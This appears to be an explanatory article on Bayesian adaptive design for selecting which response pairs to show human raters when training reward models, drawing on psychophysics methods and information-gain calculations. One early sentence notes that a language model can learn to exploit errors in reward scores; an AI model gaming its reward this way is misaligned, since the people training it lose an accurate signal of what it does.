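# Choosing which questions to ask human raters: Bayesian adaptive design for reward models, and what happens when raters change

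## Reward models, rater questions and the assumption of a fixed rater

Bayesian adaptive design is a way of choosing which questions to ask people when an investigator can ask only a limited number. She picks each question, or each small batch, based on the answers so far, and favours the questions she expects to learn most from. The method developed in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and in neuroimaging. Machine-learning researchers now use it to find out which of a language model's responses people prefer.

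A query is one question put to a rater, the person who answers it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a typical query from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. A query that asks a rater to choose between two responses is a pairwise comparison, and the answer gives at most one bit of information.

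A reward model is trained on many such bits to score responses to a prompt, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. Engineers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the final output layer with one that produces a single number. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model stands in for the raters. It scores the language model's responses, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Errors in the scores carry over because the language model can learn to exploit them.

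Comparisons became the usual form of feedback because they are easy to give. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 textbook with the same title as the survey, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some teams ask for finer judgments. In early work at Anthropic, raters used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the researchers reduced these ratings to binary choices before training on them. The preferred response is not necessarily good, because both may be wrong and the rater then picks the less wrong one.

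### Why answers are scarce

In a later chapter of the textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs roughly $500,000 over six weeks, enough for 50,000 comparisons at ten dollars each, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Comparisons are hard to stockpile because they help most when the responses come from the current family of models, so a team that trains a new model soon wants new comparisons.

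But even the simplest reward model has many weights to learn. Its score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a small model by present standards, so 4,096 weights must be estimated from noisy one-bit answers.

AI judges now do much of the rating. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisier but less biased than AI preferences. Human preference data is still used in training. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's hired workers, although the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

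### From scores to choices

To learn scores from choices, one needs a rule that connects the two. The standard one dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two responses. The probability that the rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The number β is the rater's choice sensitivity, which measures how strongly a difference in score changes the probability of a choice. Suppose A has a score of 2, B has a score of 1, and β is 1. The difference in score is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that the rater picks A. The rater still picks B about 27 times in 100, without any carelessness or change of mind. For the same pair, the probability of picking A falls to 0.55, which is hard to tell from a coin toss, if β is 0.2, and rises to 0.95 if β is 3.

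Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so comparisons cannot show whether a response is good in an absolute sense. Doubling every score and halving β also changes no probability, so β and the spread of the scores cannot be separated for a single rater. Researchers usually set β to 1 and let the scores absorb it. A separate β becomes useful when raters differ in reliability, or when one rater's reliability differs between occasions, because the ratio of one β to another can be inferred from the answers.

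Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. When each score is a weighted sum of a response's features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

### The same curve in psychophysics

Psychophysicists use this curve too, under another name. A psychometric function gives the probability of a response for each strength of a stimulus. Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015), in *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, worked with small electrical pulses to the forearm, where the person reports whether she felt the pulse. They wrote the probability of detecting a pulse of strength x as

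p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(α − x)))

Here α is the threshold, the strength that a person detects half the time, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply detection rises around the threshold. In their computer simulations the threshold started at 0.3 milliamperes and the slope was 20 per milliampere. A pulse of 0.35 milliamperes then gives β(α − x) = −1, and a detection probability of 0.73. The number is the same as in the comparison above because the formula is the same. Hold response B fixed, let A vary, and the two match term by term:

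| Detecting a pulse | Comparing A with a fixed B |
| --- | --- |
| Strength of the pulse, x | Score of A, r_A |
| Threshold, α | Score of B, r_B: the point of indifference |
| Slope, β | Choice sensitivity, β |
| "I felt it" | "A is better" |

A rater's point of indifference, where they are as likely to choose A as B, corresponds to the detection threshold, where a person is as likely to report the pulse as to miss it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters are indifferent when the two scores are equal, but a real rater's point of indifference may be elsewhere. For example, someone who leans towards whichever response appears first will choose the second only half the time even when it is somewhat better. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, a study of choices between left and right, treats the threshold as a bias added to the stimulus. For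 raters, the corresponding quantity is a criterion c, the advantage in score that response A needs before the rater is as likely to choose it as B. The difference r_A − r_B in the formula becomes r_A − r_B − c, and Bradley-Terry is the case where c is zero.

The experimenter knows the strength of the pulse because she sets it, but the scores r_A and r_B are unknown, and the purpose of the questions is to estimate them. A mistaken belief about the rater can therefore distort the estimated scores, whereas a mistaken belief about a laboratory volunteer could not change the strength of the pulse.

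Both fields also have to deal with answers that are unrelated to the question. Psychophysicists do this by adding two numbers to the curve. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of vision at the centre of the retina, these are a false-positive rate, for how often people report a light when there was none, and a lapse rate, for how often they miss a bright one. The false-positive rate, also called the guess rate, depends on the task. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives it as 0 for yes-or-no questions and 0.5 for picking the correct one of two options, since guessing is right half the time.

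That 0.5 does not carry over to preference queries, which have no correct option to guess. Suppose instead that a rater lapses on a share λ of queries and on those picks either response with equal probability. Then

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

With λ at 0.1, the 73% from before drops to 71%. The effect is larger at the extremes, where this rater will choose A no more than 95% of the time, however good A is.

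### What one answer teaches

Bayesian inference represents uncertainty by giving each possible state of affairs a probability, and revises these probabilities after each answer. The probabilities before the answer are the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the answer given, calculated for each possible state of affairs. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood for each state, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

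For a small case that can be worked out by hand, suppose the difference r_A − r_B can only be −1, 0 or +1, and each value is equally likely before the rater answers. Suppose also that β is 1 and the rater never lapses. The rater says A is better.

| r_A − r_B | Prior | Likelihood of "A is better" | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.090 | 0.179 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
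| +1 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.487 |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. One answer has raised the probability that A is really better from a third to almost a half. These posterior probabilities become the prior for the next query. If the same pair comes up and the rater says A again, the three probabilities become 0.084, 0.292 and 0.624.

How much an answer changes the probabilities depends on β. If the rater's β had been 3, the first answer alone would have raised the probability of +1 to 0.635, slightly higher than two answers from the rater with β = 1 raised it. An analyst who has β wrong therefore gives every answer the wrong weight. A designer can also use the same arithmetic before asking a query, working through both possible answers to compute its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that the answer should bring.

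### What the arithmetic takes for granted

To combine many answers, the analyst multiplies their likelihoods together, using one set of scores, one β and one λ from the first query to the last. This is legitimate only if four things hold, the fixed-rater assumptions:

1. **Constant preferences.** The scores that describe what the rater likes, and the criterion c, stay the same throughout. A rater who reads over lunch about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, and comes back stricter about health questions, breaks this assumption.
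2. **Constant sensitivity and lapse rate.** Neither β nor λ changes. Late on a Friday the same rater skims, and misses differences she would have caught on Monday. Then her phone buzzes and she clicks without reading. The skimming lowers β, and the clicking raises λ.
3. **Independent answers, given these.** Once the scores, β, λ and c are fixed, earlier answers are no further help in predicting the next one. A rater who recognises a pair from an hour ago and repeats her choice from memory breaks this. In the worked case above, the second "A is better" would then have added nothing, and the probability of +1 should have stayed at 0.487 when the multiplication gave 0.624.
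4. **Asking changes nothing.** The queries leave the rater as they found her. Suppose a pair of responses differ only in that one cites its sources. A rater who had never given a thought to citations now looks for them in every response that follows.

Items 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Answering from memory distorts a rater's answer but doesn't change what she likes. A rater who has discovered citations now likes something new, and the queries she happened to get helped shape that new preference.

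Hardly anyone defends these assumptions as literally true. Doll and colleagues describe the first two as normal practice in psychophysics, where they are called stationarity, and list fatigue, lost attention and changing criteria as ordinary ways for them to fail. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, says that preferences drift during and after labelling, and that they depend on context and framing. Liu and colleagues add that a rater may be highly reliable on one kind of prompt and much less so on another, in which case no single β describes her even within one morning. The size of such changes in practice has to be measured.

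Two raters can satisfy all four assumptions for months and still disagree about every poem they read. The plain Bradley-Terry reward model has one set of scores for everybody. Liu and colleagues discuss several ways to relax that, including a separate β for each rater and reward models fitted to individuals or groups. Giving each rater her own scores and her own β accounts for the disagreement, but those numbers are still constants, so they will be wrong for a rater who changes between the first query and the last.

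## Calculating how much a question should teach

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced expected information gain as a way to compare experiments. He was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than reach a decision, and he measured knowledge with the entropy Claude Shannon had introduced a few years earlier.

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

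H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469, and a coin with two heads has none. The logarithm makes information add up. Finding out which of eight equally likely things is true is worth 3 bits, and which of four, 2 bits. Someone who finds out both, where the two are unrelated, has gained 5. Foster (2021), in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*, notes Shannon's proof that, given some technical conditions, only measures based on entropy have this property. That makes entropy a natural choice when one question follows another.

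### From uncertainty about the rater to uncertainty about the answer

Let θ stand for everything unknown about the rater: the scores, the criterion c, the choice sensitivity β and the lapse rate λ. D is the record of her answers so far, x is a query the designer might ask next, and y is the answer to it. The calculation starts from the posterior after n answers (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

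(1) p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

Three of the fixed-rater assumptions are used here. Every factor contains the same θ, with no time index, so the rater's preferences are assumed constant (assumption 1), as are β and λ (assumption 2). Each factor depends on its own query but not on earlier answers, which is the independence assumption (assumption 3). In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023) state the constancy assumption explicitly for psychology experiments: traits may differ between participants but are consistent within each participant.

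The expected information gain of x is the entropy now, minus the average entropy once the answer is in:

(2) gain(x) = H(θ | D) − average over y of H(θ | D, x, y)

The average weights each answer by the probability the designer gives it. Assumption 4, that asking changes nothing, enters at this line because H(θ | D) does not depend on the query x. The designer assumes that, whichever query she picks, the rater still has the preferences reflected in the earlier answers. If the query itself makes the rater start to care about citations, line (2) subtracts the uncertainty about the rater's new preferences from the uncertainty about the old ones.

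An entropy is an average of logarithms, so line (2) can also take this form:

(3) gain(x) = average over θ and y of log₂ ( p(θ | D, x, y) / p(θ | D) )

That step is algebra and brings in nothing new. Bayes' rule then replaces the ratio with one about answers:

(4) gain(x) = average over θ and y of log₂ ( p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, D) )

Here the designer extends assumptions 1 to 3 to an answer the rater has not yet given. She assumes that the rater will answer x with the same θ that produced D, and that D has no further influence on the rater.

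Lines (3) and (4) are two ways of writing the mutual information between θ and y, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is symmetrical, so what the answer should teach about the rater equals what full knowledge of the rater would teach about the answer. Splitting the logarithm in line (4) makes this visible:

(5) gain(x) = H(y | x, D) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ)

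H(y | x, D) is the designer's uncertainty about the answer. The average she subtracts is the uncertainty that would remain even if she knew the rater perfectly, because the rater is not always consistent.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) applied line (5) to preference queries in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because the gain is large where plausible settings of θ confidently predict different answers. (Foster traces the formula itself to work by Sebastiani and Wynn in 2000.) Line (5) is easier to compute than line (2) because it measures uncertainty about the answer, which has two possible values, rather than about θ, which may have thousands of dimensions. With 1,000 candidate pairs, a designer who uses line (2) must compute a new posterior for each pair and each answer,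 2,000 in all, before asking anything. With line (5), she needs only the posterior she already has.

In practice she draws a sample of θ values from that posterior, calculates the probability of "A is better" under each, and puts these probabilities into line (5). Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Asking Easy Questions* to learn what people wanted from a robot, and searched a pool of 500,000 candidate queries.

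The earlier case, in which r_A − r_B was −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, makes a quick test of the calculation. The query should yield 0.11 bits if β is 1, 0.48 bits if β is 3, and only 0.005 bits if β is 0.2. The same question therefore yields about a hundred times as much information from a rater with β = 3 as from one with β = 0.2.

### Three queries compared

Suppose a designer thinks that a rater cares mostly about sources or mostly about brevity, and gives each a probability of one half. She has three queries to choose from:

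- Query A sets a long response with citations against a short one without.
- Query B sets two similar responses side by side, the first with one more citation and one more sentence.
- Query C sets a concise, well-sourced response against a rambling one with no sources.

The table gives the probability that the rater picks the first response, and then the two terms of line (5).

| Query | If she wants sources | If she wants brevity | Designer's prediction | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy, rater known | Gain (bits) |
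| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.307 | 0.275 | 0.032 |

Question A should teach the designer about eighteen times as much as question B. The designer is equally unsure how the rater will answer each one, so choosing by predictive uncertainty alone would rank them equally. Nearly all the uncertainty about B comes from the rater's own hesitation, which she would feel whichever kind of person she is.

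Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. The question "4.9 or 5.1?" splits the range in half, but no owner could answer it reliably. Houlsby and colleagues found that a method that uses only the entropy of the predicted answer does badly when noisy cases cluster near the boundary between the two answers. The method matches BALD only when the answers have no noise.

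Query C fails for a different reason. The rater will almost certainly choose the concise, sourced response, which raises the probability that she wants sources only from 0.50 to 0.52. About one time in eighteen she will choose the rambling response, which raises the probability that she wants brevity to 0.91. But she might also choose it by mistake. If the designer assumes that she lapses and answers at random on a tenth of queries, the probability that she wants brevity rises only to 0.70. The same assumption reduces the gain from query A by about a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.42 bits.

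Now suppose the designer asks A and the rater picks the long response with citations. The probability that the rater wants sources rises to 0.9, and the recalculated gains are 0.21 bits for A, 0.02 for C and 0.01 for B. The designer should therefore ask A again or, better, a new pair of the same kind, which the rater cannot answer from memory. Predictive uncertainty alone is now a worse guide than before. The designer predicts a 58% chance that the rater will pick the first response in B and an 82% chance in A. B's answer is therefore more uncertain, so a designer using this measure would ask B next, despite its smaller gain.

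All these gains concern one unknown, the rater's taste, but a designer has to decide which unknowns to learn about. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) lists telling rival models apart, estimating a model's parameters and predicting future observations as possible aims. Different aims can favour different queries. A pair with an obvious winner can reveal a lot about how often the rater lapses but almost nothing about her preferences. A designer who wants to learn only the scores can average over β and λ before computing the entropies. Houlsby and colleagues derive this variant for parameters of no direct interest.

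### Fisher information and D-optimality

Working with the full posterior of a reward model with 4,096 weights takes a lot of computation, so designers often use Fisher information instead. Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the true value of a parameter. When it is high, the parameter can be estimated precisely from the answers.

Take the simplest case, in which a response's score is a weight w times a single feature, and the two responses differ by d in that feature. The probability p that the rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−βwd)), and one answer carries this much Fisher information about w:

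I(w) = β² p(1 − p) d²

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It peaks at 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to choose either response, and approaches zero as the choice becomes obvious. The term d² is larger for pairs that differ more in the feature, but a large difference also makes the choice more obvious, which reduces p(1 − p). With β and w both at 1, the product of the two terms is 0.01 for a difference of 0.2, 0.20 for a difference of 1, 0.44 for 2.4 and 0.17 for 5. The best pair for learning this weight is therefore one on which the rater chooses A about 92% of the time.

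*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the obvious pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. If the designer wants to learn the criterion c instead, the d² drops out, and the best query is one the rater is equally likely to answer either way.

Because β is squared, a rater whose β has halved gives a quarter of the information per answer on a pair near 50–50, so it takes four of her answers to provide as much as one did before.

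With many weights, the information is a matrix, and each query adds β² p(1 − p) times the products of its feature differences to that matrix. A D-optimal design is the set of queries that maximizes the matrix's determinant. As the determinant grows, the volume of the region of plausible weights shrinks.

Suppose there are two features, length and number of citations, and the designer's best guess for both weights is zero. Every p is then 0.5, and with β at 1, a pair that differs by one unit in one feature adds 0.25 to that feature's entry. Two pairs that differ only in length give 0.5 for length and 0 for citations. The determinant is the product of the two entries, so it is zero. One pair of each kind gives 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, which is the better score. A Bayesian version also counts the information in the prior, which adds 1 to each entry if each weight has a prior variance of 1. The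 two choices then score 1.5 and about 1.56, so asking one question about each feature is still better, but by a smaller relative margin.

D-optimality approximates expected information gain when there are many answers. The posterior is then close to a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The entropy of a normal distribution increases with the determinant of its covariance matrix, so maximising the determinant of the information matrix is nearly the same as minimising the expected entropy. Foster shows that the two criteria agree exactly for linear models with normal noise. For choices between responses, the match is approximate and is weakest at the start, when there are few answers. The formula also includes p, which depends on the scores the designer is trying to learn, so she has to use her current estimates of them.

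The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes this approach as a principled alternative to rules of thumb for selecting pairs. Shen and colleagues use it on the last layer of the reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of features, so the formula applies.

### Looking one step ahead or several

The designer with queries A, B and C chose whichever was best at that moment, as if it were the last query she would ask. This is called greedy selection, and it can miss queries that are useful only in combination.

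Foster gives an abstract example, restated here for a rater. A designer wants to know whether a rater prefers formal or casual responses, but doesn't know whether the buttons on the rater's screen are swapped. Each possibility has a probability of one half. The designer can ask a test query with an obvious right answer, which shows whether the buttons are swapped, or a query about formality. Neither answer alone gives any information about the rater's preference, but the two together reveal it. A greedy designer therefore computes a gain of zero for both queries and has no reason to choose either over an irrelevant one. If she also counts information about the buttons, the test query has a gain of one bit.

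When θ includes every unknown and the answers are independent given θ, such traps disappear. Each further query then adds no more information, on average, than it would have added earlier, and a fixed set of queries chosen greedily has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible set of that size. Foster reports the same 63% for a designer who reacts to the answers, provided the rater never errs, and a weaker guarantee for noisy raters. The weaker guarantee still requires independence, so it no longer holds if a rater answers from memory. Paninski showed in 2005 that, if the model of the rater is right and some technical conditions are met, greedy selection in the long run leaves no more uncertainty, measured by the determinant, than picking queries at random.

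Planning more than one query ahead quickly increases the computation required. With 1,000 candidate pairs, a greedy designer computes 1,000 gains. Planning two queries ahead requires another 1,000 gains for each of the two possible answers to each pair, or about 2 million in total, and planning three ahead requires 4 billion. Greedy selection is therefore the usual choice, and Foster observes that it rarely fails as badly in experimental design as it can in other planning problems.

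### Choosing a batch

Rating campaigns can rarely wait for each answer before choosing the next query. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that teams often collect preference data in batches because coordinating human raters is costly. The designer must then calculate the gain of the whole batch, which is not the sum of the gains of its individual queries.

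For example, two pairs like query A are each worth 0.53 bits alone. Once a rater answers one, whichever answer they give, the other is worth only 0.21 bits, so the batch is worth 0.74 bits rather than 1.06. A designer who picks the queries with the highest individual gains therefore tends to fill the batch with near-duplicates.

An exact calculation has to consider every possible pattern of answers. Ten queries have 1,024 patterns, and fifty have about a quadrillion. D-optimality avoids this because the determinant accounts for overlap between queries without listing the possible answers. Finding the best batch is still too hard, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start with every candidate included, calculate how much the determinant would change if each candidate's weight changed slightly, and keep the candidates with the largest effect.

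Han and colleagues go further and choose every pair before collecting any ratings. Their criterion also uses an information matrix, but gives more weight to the directions that most affect the quality of the final language model. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, the designer cannot use earlier ratings to choose later pairs. Foster notes that a fixed design can be arbitrarily worse than the best adaptive one.

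### What the prior does

Sloman and colleagues explain that in adaptive design, the designer uses the prior in two ways. It is her starting point for learning from the answers, and she also uses it to predict the answers when choosing which queries to ask. A poor prior can therefore mislead her both in choosing queries and in learning from the answers.

Suppose the designer starts out 90% sure that a rater wants sources, but the rater wants brevity. The designer expects query A to reduce her uncertainty by 0.21 bits. Nine times in ten, though, the rater picks the short response, which moves her towards the truth but takes her from 90% sure to 50–50. Averaged over both answers, her uncertainty rises by 0.44 bits. Expected information gain measures how much more certain she should expect to become under her prior. If that prior is bad, this can differ from how much more accurate her beliefs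 become.

The harm from a poor prior depends on the goal. In simulations by Sloman and colleagues, adaptive design with a poor prior still estimated parameters better than other design methods did. But when the goal was to decide between rival models, a poor prior could lead to the wrong model, and adaptive design made this worse. Deciding whether a rater has become careless or has changed her standards is a choice between models, so it carries this risk. Houlsby and colleagues found that BALD occasionally did poorly on the first few queries, and they suggest choosing those at random.

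The posterior needs no correction for how the designer chose the queries, because the probability of choosing a given query appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. But leaving out the correction relies on the model of the rater being right. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) deals with AI judges whose errors balance out over an ordinary mix of comparisons. Adaptive selection changes the mix, so the errors may no longer balance.

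### When to stop asking

The designer usually learns less from each answer as they become surer, and at some point another query is not worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each query from its expected gain, and stop when the result is negative for every query. The penalty can differ between queries, and might include the time a query takes to answer or how many similar ones the person has already seen. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) repeats the rule but limits it to information gain, because it does not carry over easily to volume removal, an older criterion for choosing queries.

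To use the rule, a designer has to put the gain and the cost in the same units. If a comparison costs ten dollars and she would pay forty dollars for one bit of information, the cost of each comparison is equivalent to 0.25 bits. She computes the gain from line (1), which assumes that θ doesn't change, so she may stop too early with a rater whose tastes have changed since giving most of the answers.

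Bıyık and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal, but the proof assumes the later queries are fixed in advance. A designer who can react to answers sometimes does better by continuing when the rule would have her stop. In the earlier example, the rater wants sources with a probability of 0.9. Query A would bring 0.21 bits and costs 0.25, so the designer would stop under the rule. But she could ask A once, and ask another query like it only if the answer surprises her. A surprise has a probability of 18% and would return her belief to 50–50, where a query like A is worth 0.53 bits. On average, this plan brings 0.307 bits and costs 0.295. The net gain is only 0.012, so the simple rule loses little here, and it takes much less computation than a full plan.

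## Adaptive testing in psychophysics and neuroimaging

Measuring a single psychometric function can take hundreds of answers, and volunteers often lose patience before then. In the traditional procedure, the method of constant stimuli, an experimenter picks a few stimulus strengths in advance and presents each many times. Many of the trials use stimuli that the volunteer always notices or always misses, and those answers reveal little about the threshold. Psychophysicists developed adaptive methods to avoid this waste.

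### One threshold, trial by trial

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how strong an electrical pulse to the forearm must be for a volunteer to feel it half the time. She takes the slope of the psychometric function to be 20 per milliampere, as in the simulations by Doll and colleagues, and assumes that the volunteer never lapses. She also assumes that the threshold is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 milliamperes, each equally likely. She can set the pulse to any multiple of 0.05 milliamperes.

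She computes the expected information gain of each pulse strength. A strength of 0.30 has the highest, at 0.54 bits. A strength of 0.10 has only 0.21 bits, because the volunteer will probably miss the pulse unless his threshold is the lowest of the five. She presents 0.30, and he doesn't feel it. The table shows the probability of each threshold after each of the first three trials.

| Trial | Pulse | Answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
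| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.30 | No | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.200 | 0.352 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.016 | 0.103 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 0.35 | No | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.212 | 0.577 | 0.200 |

After the first answer, the best pulse is 0.40, with a gain of 0.32 bits. He feels it. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 are now equally probable, so she tries 0.35, halfway between them, and he misses it. Three answers have reduced the entropy from 2.32 to 1.47 bits, and the posterior mean is 0.397. She would next present 0.40 again, for 0.20 bits, and continue until she reaches a fixed number of trials or the posterior is narrow enough.

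### From staircases to QUEST+

A staircase chooses each stimulus without using probabilities. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby, 2022) traces the simplest version to a 1948 paper by Dixon and Mood. The experimenter weakens the stimulus by one step after each correct answer and strengthens it by one step after each error. The strength ends up moving up and down around the level where 50% of answers are correct. If the experimenter waits for two correct answers in a row before weakening the stimulus, the strength settles around the level where two in a row have a probability of one half, so each answer has a 1/√2, or about 71%, chance of being correct.

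Staircases use only the last answer or two. In 1980 Pentland proposed "best PEST", which refits the psychometric function to all the answers after every trial and uses the fit to choose the next stimulus strength. Fitting can fail when there are few answers, for instance if the volunteer has said yes every time, so the experimenter needs another way to choose the first few strengths.

Watson and Pelli's QUEST, from 1983, avoids this problem by using a prior. The experimenter fixes the slope, guess rate and lapse rate, keeps a posterior for the threshold alone, and presents each stimulus at the current best estimate of that threshold. *Validation of the adaptive scan method in the quest for time-efficient methods*, which compares hearing tests, sets the guess rate to 0.5, the lapse rate to 0.077 and the target to 80% correct. For detecting a short gap in noise, it uses a starting guess of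 4 milliseconds. The final estimate is the mean of the posterior after the last trial.

However, testing at the threshold reveals little about the slope, because a volunteer detects a stimulus there half the time whether the curve is steep or shallow. As with the pairs that best reveal a weight, the pulses that best reveal the slope are those he answers the same way about 92% of the time, either detecting or missing them. With a slope of 20 per milliampere, these pulses are 0.12 milliamperes above or below the threshold. The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates threshold and slope together and chooses each stimulus to maximize expected information gain.

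Watson's QUEST+ (2017) extends the idea to stimuli that vary in several ways at once, to more than two possible answers and to any number of parameters. It can measure, for example, how well someone sees striped patterns of different contrast and fineness. Researchers were slow to adopt it, and *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (2022) lists fewer than ten published studies that had used it on real observers. (The PSE, or point of subjective equality, is the psychophysicist's term for a point of indifference.) Only one of those studies compared it with a staircase. The two methods agreed well, and QUEST+ was fast and gave more repeatable results. Such comparisons matter because much of the evidence for adaptive methods comes from simulated observers, who may not behave like real ones.

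Kristensen and colleagues show that adaptive trial selection also biases the usual estimates in small samples, particularly the slope, although they still approach the true values as trials accumulate. Reducing this bias may require extra trials, which would offset some of the savings from adaptive selection. Estimates of a rater's choice sensitivity β from a short adaptive session are likely to have the same problem.

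### How many trials it saves

Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, found that about 25 yes-no trials were enough for a reasonably precise threshold estimate. The standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.15 log units, so estimates were typically within a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 of the true threshold.

Yes-no questions are efficient, but their well-known weakness is that some people say yes at the slightest hint of a signal while others wait until they are sure. To separate this habit from sensitivity, Lesmes and colleagues use d′, the distance between the average internal responses to a signal and to a blank, measured in standard deviations. They define the threshold as the contrast at which d′ is 1. At this threshold, observers who say yes on 2.5%, 10% and 40% of blank trials will detect the signal 17%, 39% and 77% of the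 time, respectively. An experimenter who instead defined the threshold as the contrast detected 50% of the time would report three different thresholds for these observers, even though their eyesight is equally good.

Most laboratories therefore prefer forced choice, in which the signal appears in one of two intervals and the observer picks which. But guesses are right half the time, so each answer gives less information. In earlier studies that Lesmes and colleagues cite, yes-no threshold estimates had a quarter to half the standard deviation of forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials. Lesmes and colleagues kept the yes-no question and estimated the observer's criterion along with the threshold. This requires some trials with very weak signals, where a "yes" reveals a lenient criterion. With human volunteers, the new methods agreed with each other and with the method of constant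 stimuli to within about 12% on average. A designer who treats a rater's criterion c as one of the unknowns to estimate is taking the same approach.

*Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* (Baek and Park, 2023) reports a larger saving. Measuring how accuracy improves when people take longer to answer conventionally requires around 100 trials at each of six to eight response times. In a flanker task, where volunteers had to respond to a central target and ignore the distracting items beside it, an eighth of the conventional number of trials gave curves that agreed closely with those from the full set.

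Some of that saving may come from how Baek and Park analysed the data rather than from choosing better trials. They fitted a curve to individual answers, whereas the conventional procedure estimates accuracy separately at each response time. In simulations of an earlier version, they found their method two to six times as efficient as the conventional one.

Their experiment also had to serve two purposes with one stimulus. Each block mixed trials with helpful and unhelpful flankers, and all of them had to share one response time. Baek and Park describe a hypothetical case in which the best time for one kind of trial yields almost no information about the other. They add the expected gains for both kinds and choose the time with the highest total.

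### Telling models apart

Sometimes an experimenter cares more about which of two theories is right than about the values of their parameters. Psychologists usually call choosing trials for this purpose adaptive design optimization. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* (Sanchez, Daunizeau and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with an example from Cavagnaro and colleagues about forgetting. Participants memorise 30 words and try to recall them after t seconds. The probability of recalling a word is a(t + 1)^(−b) under the power model and a·e^(−bt) under the exponential model.

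If a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, the power model predicts that people recall 61% of the words after one second and 31% after ten. The exponential model predicts the same two percentages if a is 0.654 and b is 0.076, so no number of tests at these delays could separate the two curves. A single test after 100 seconds would be more informative, because the power model predicts about four words out of thirty at that delay and the exponential model predicts none.

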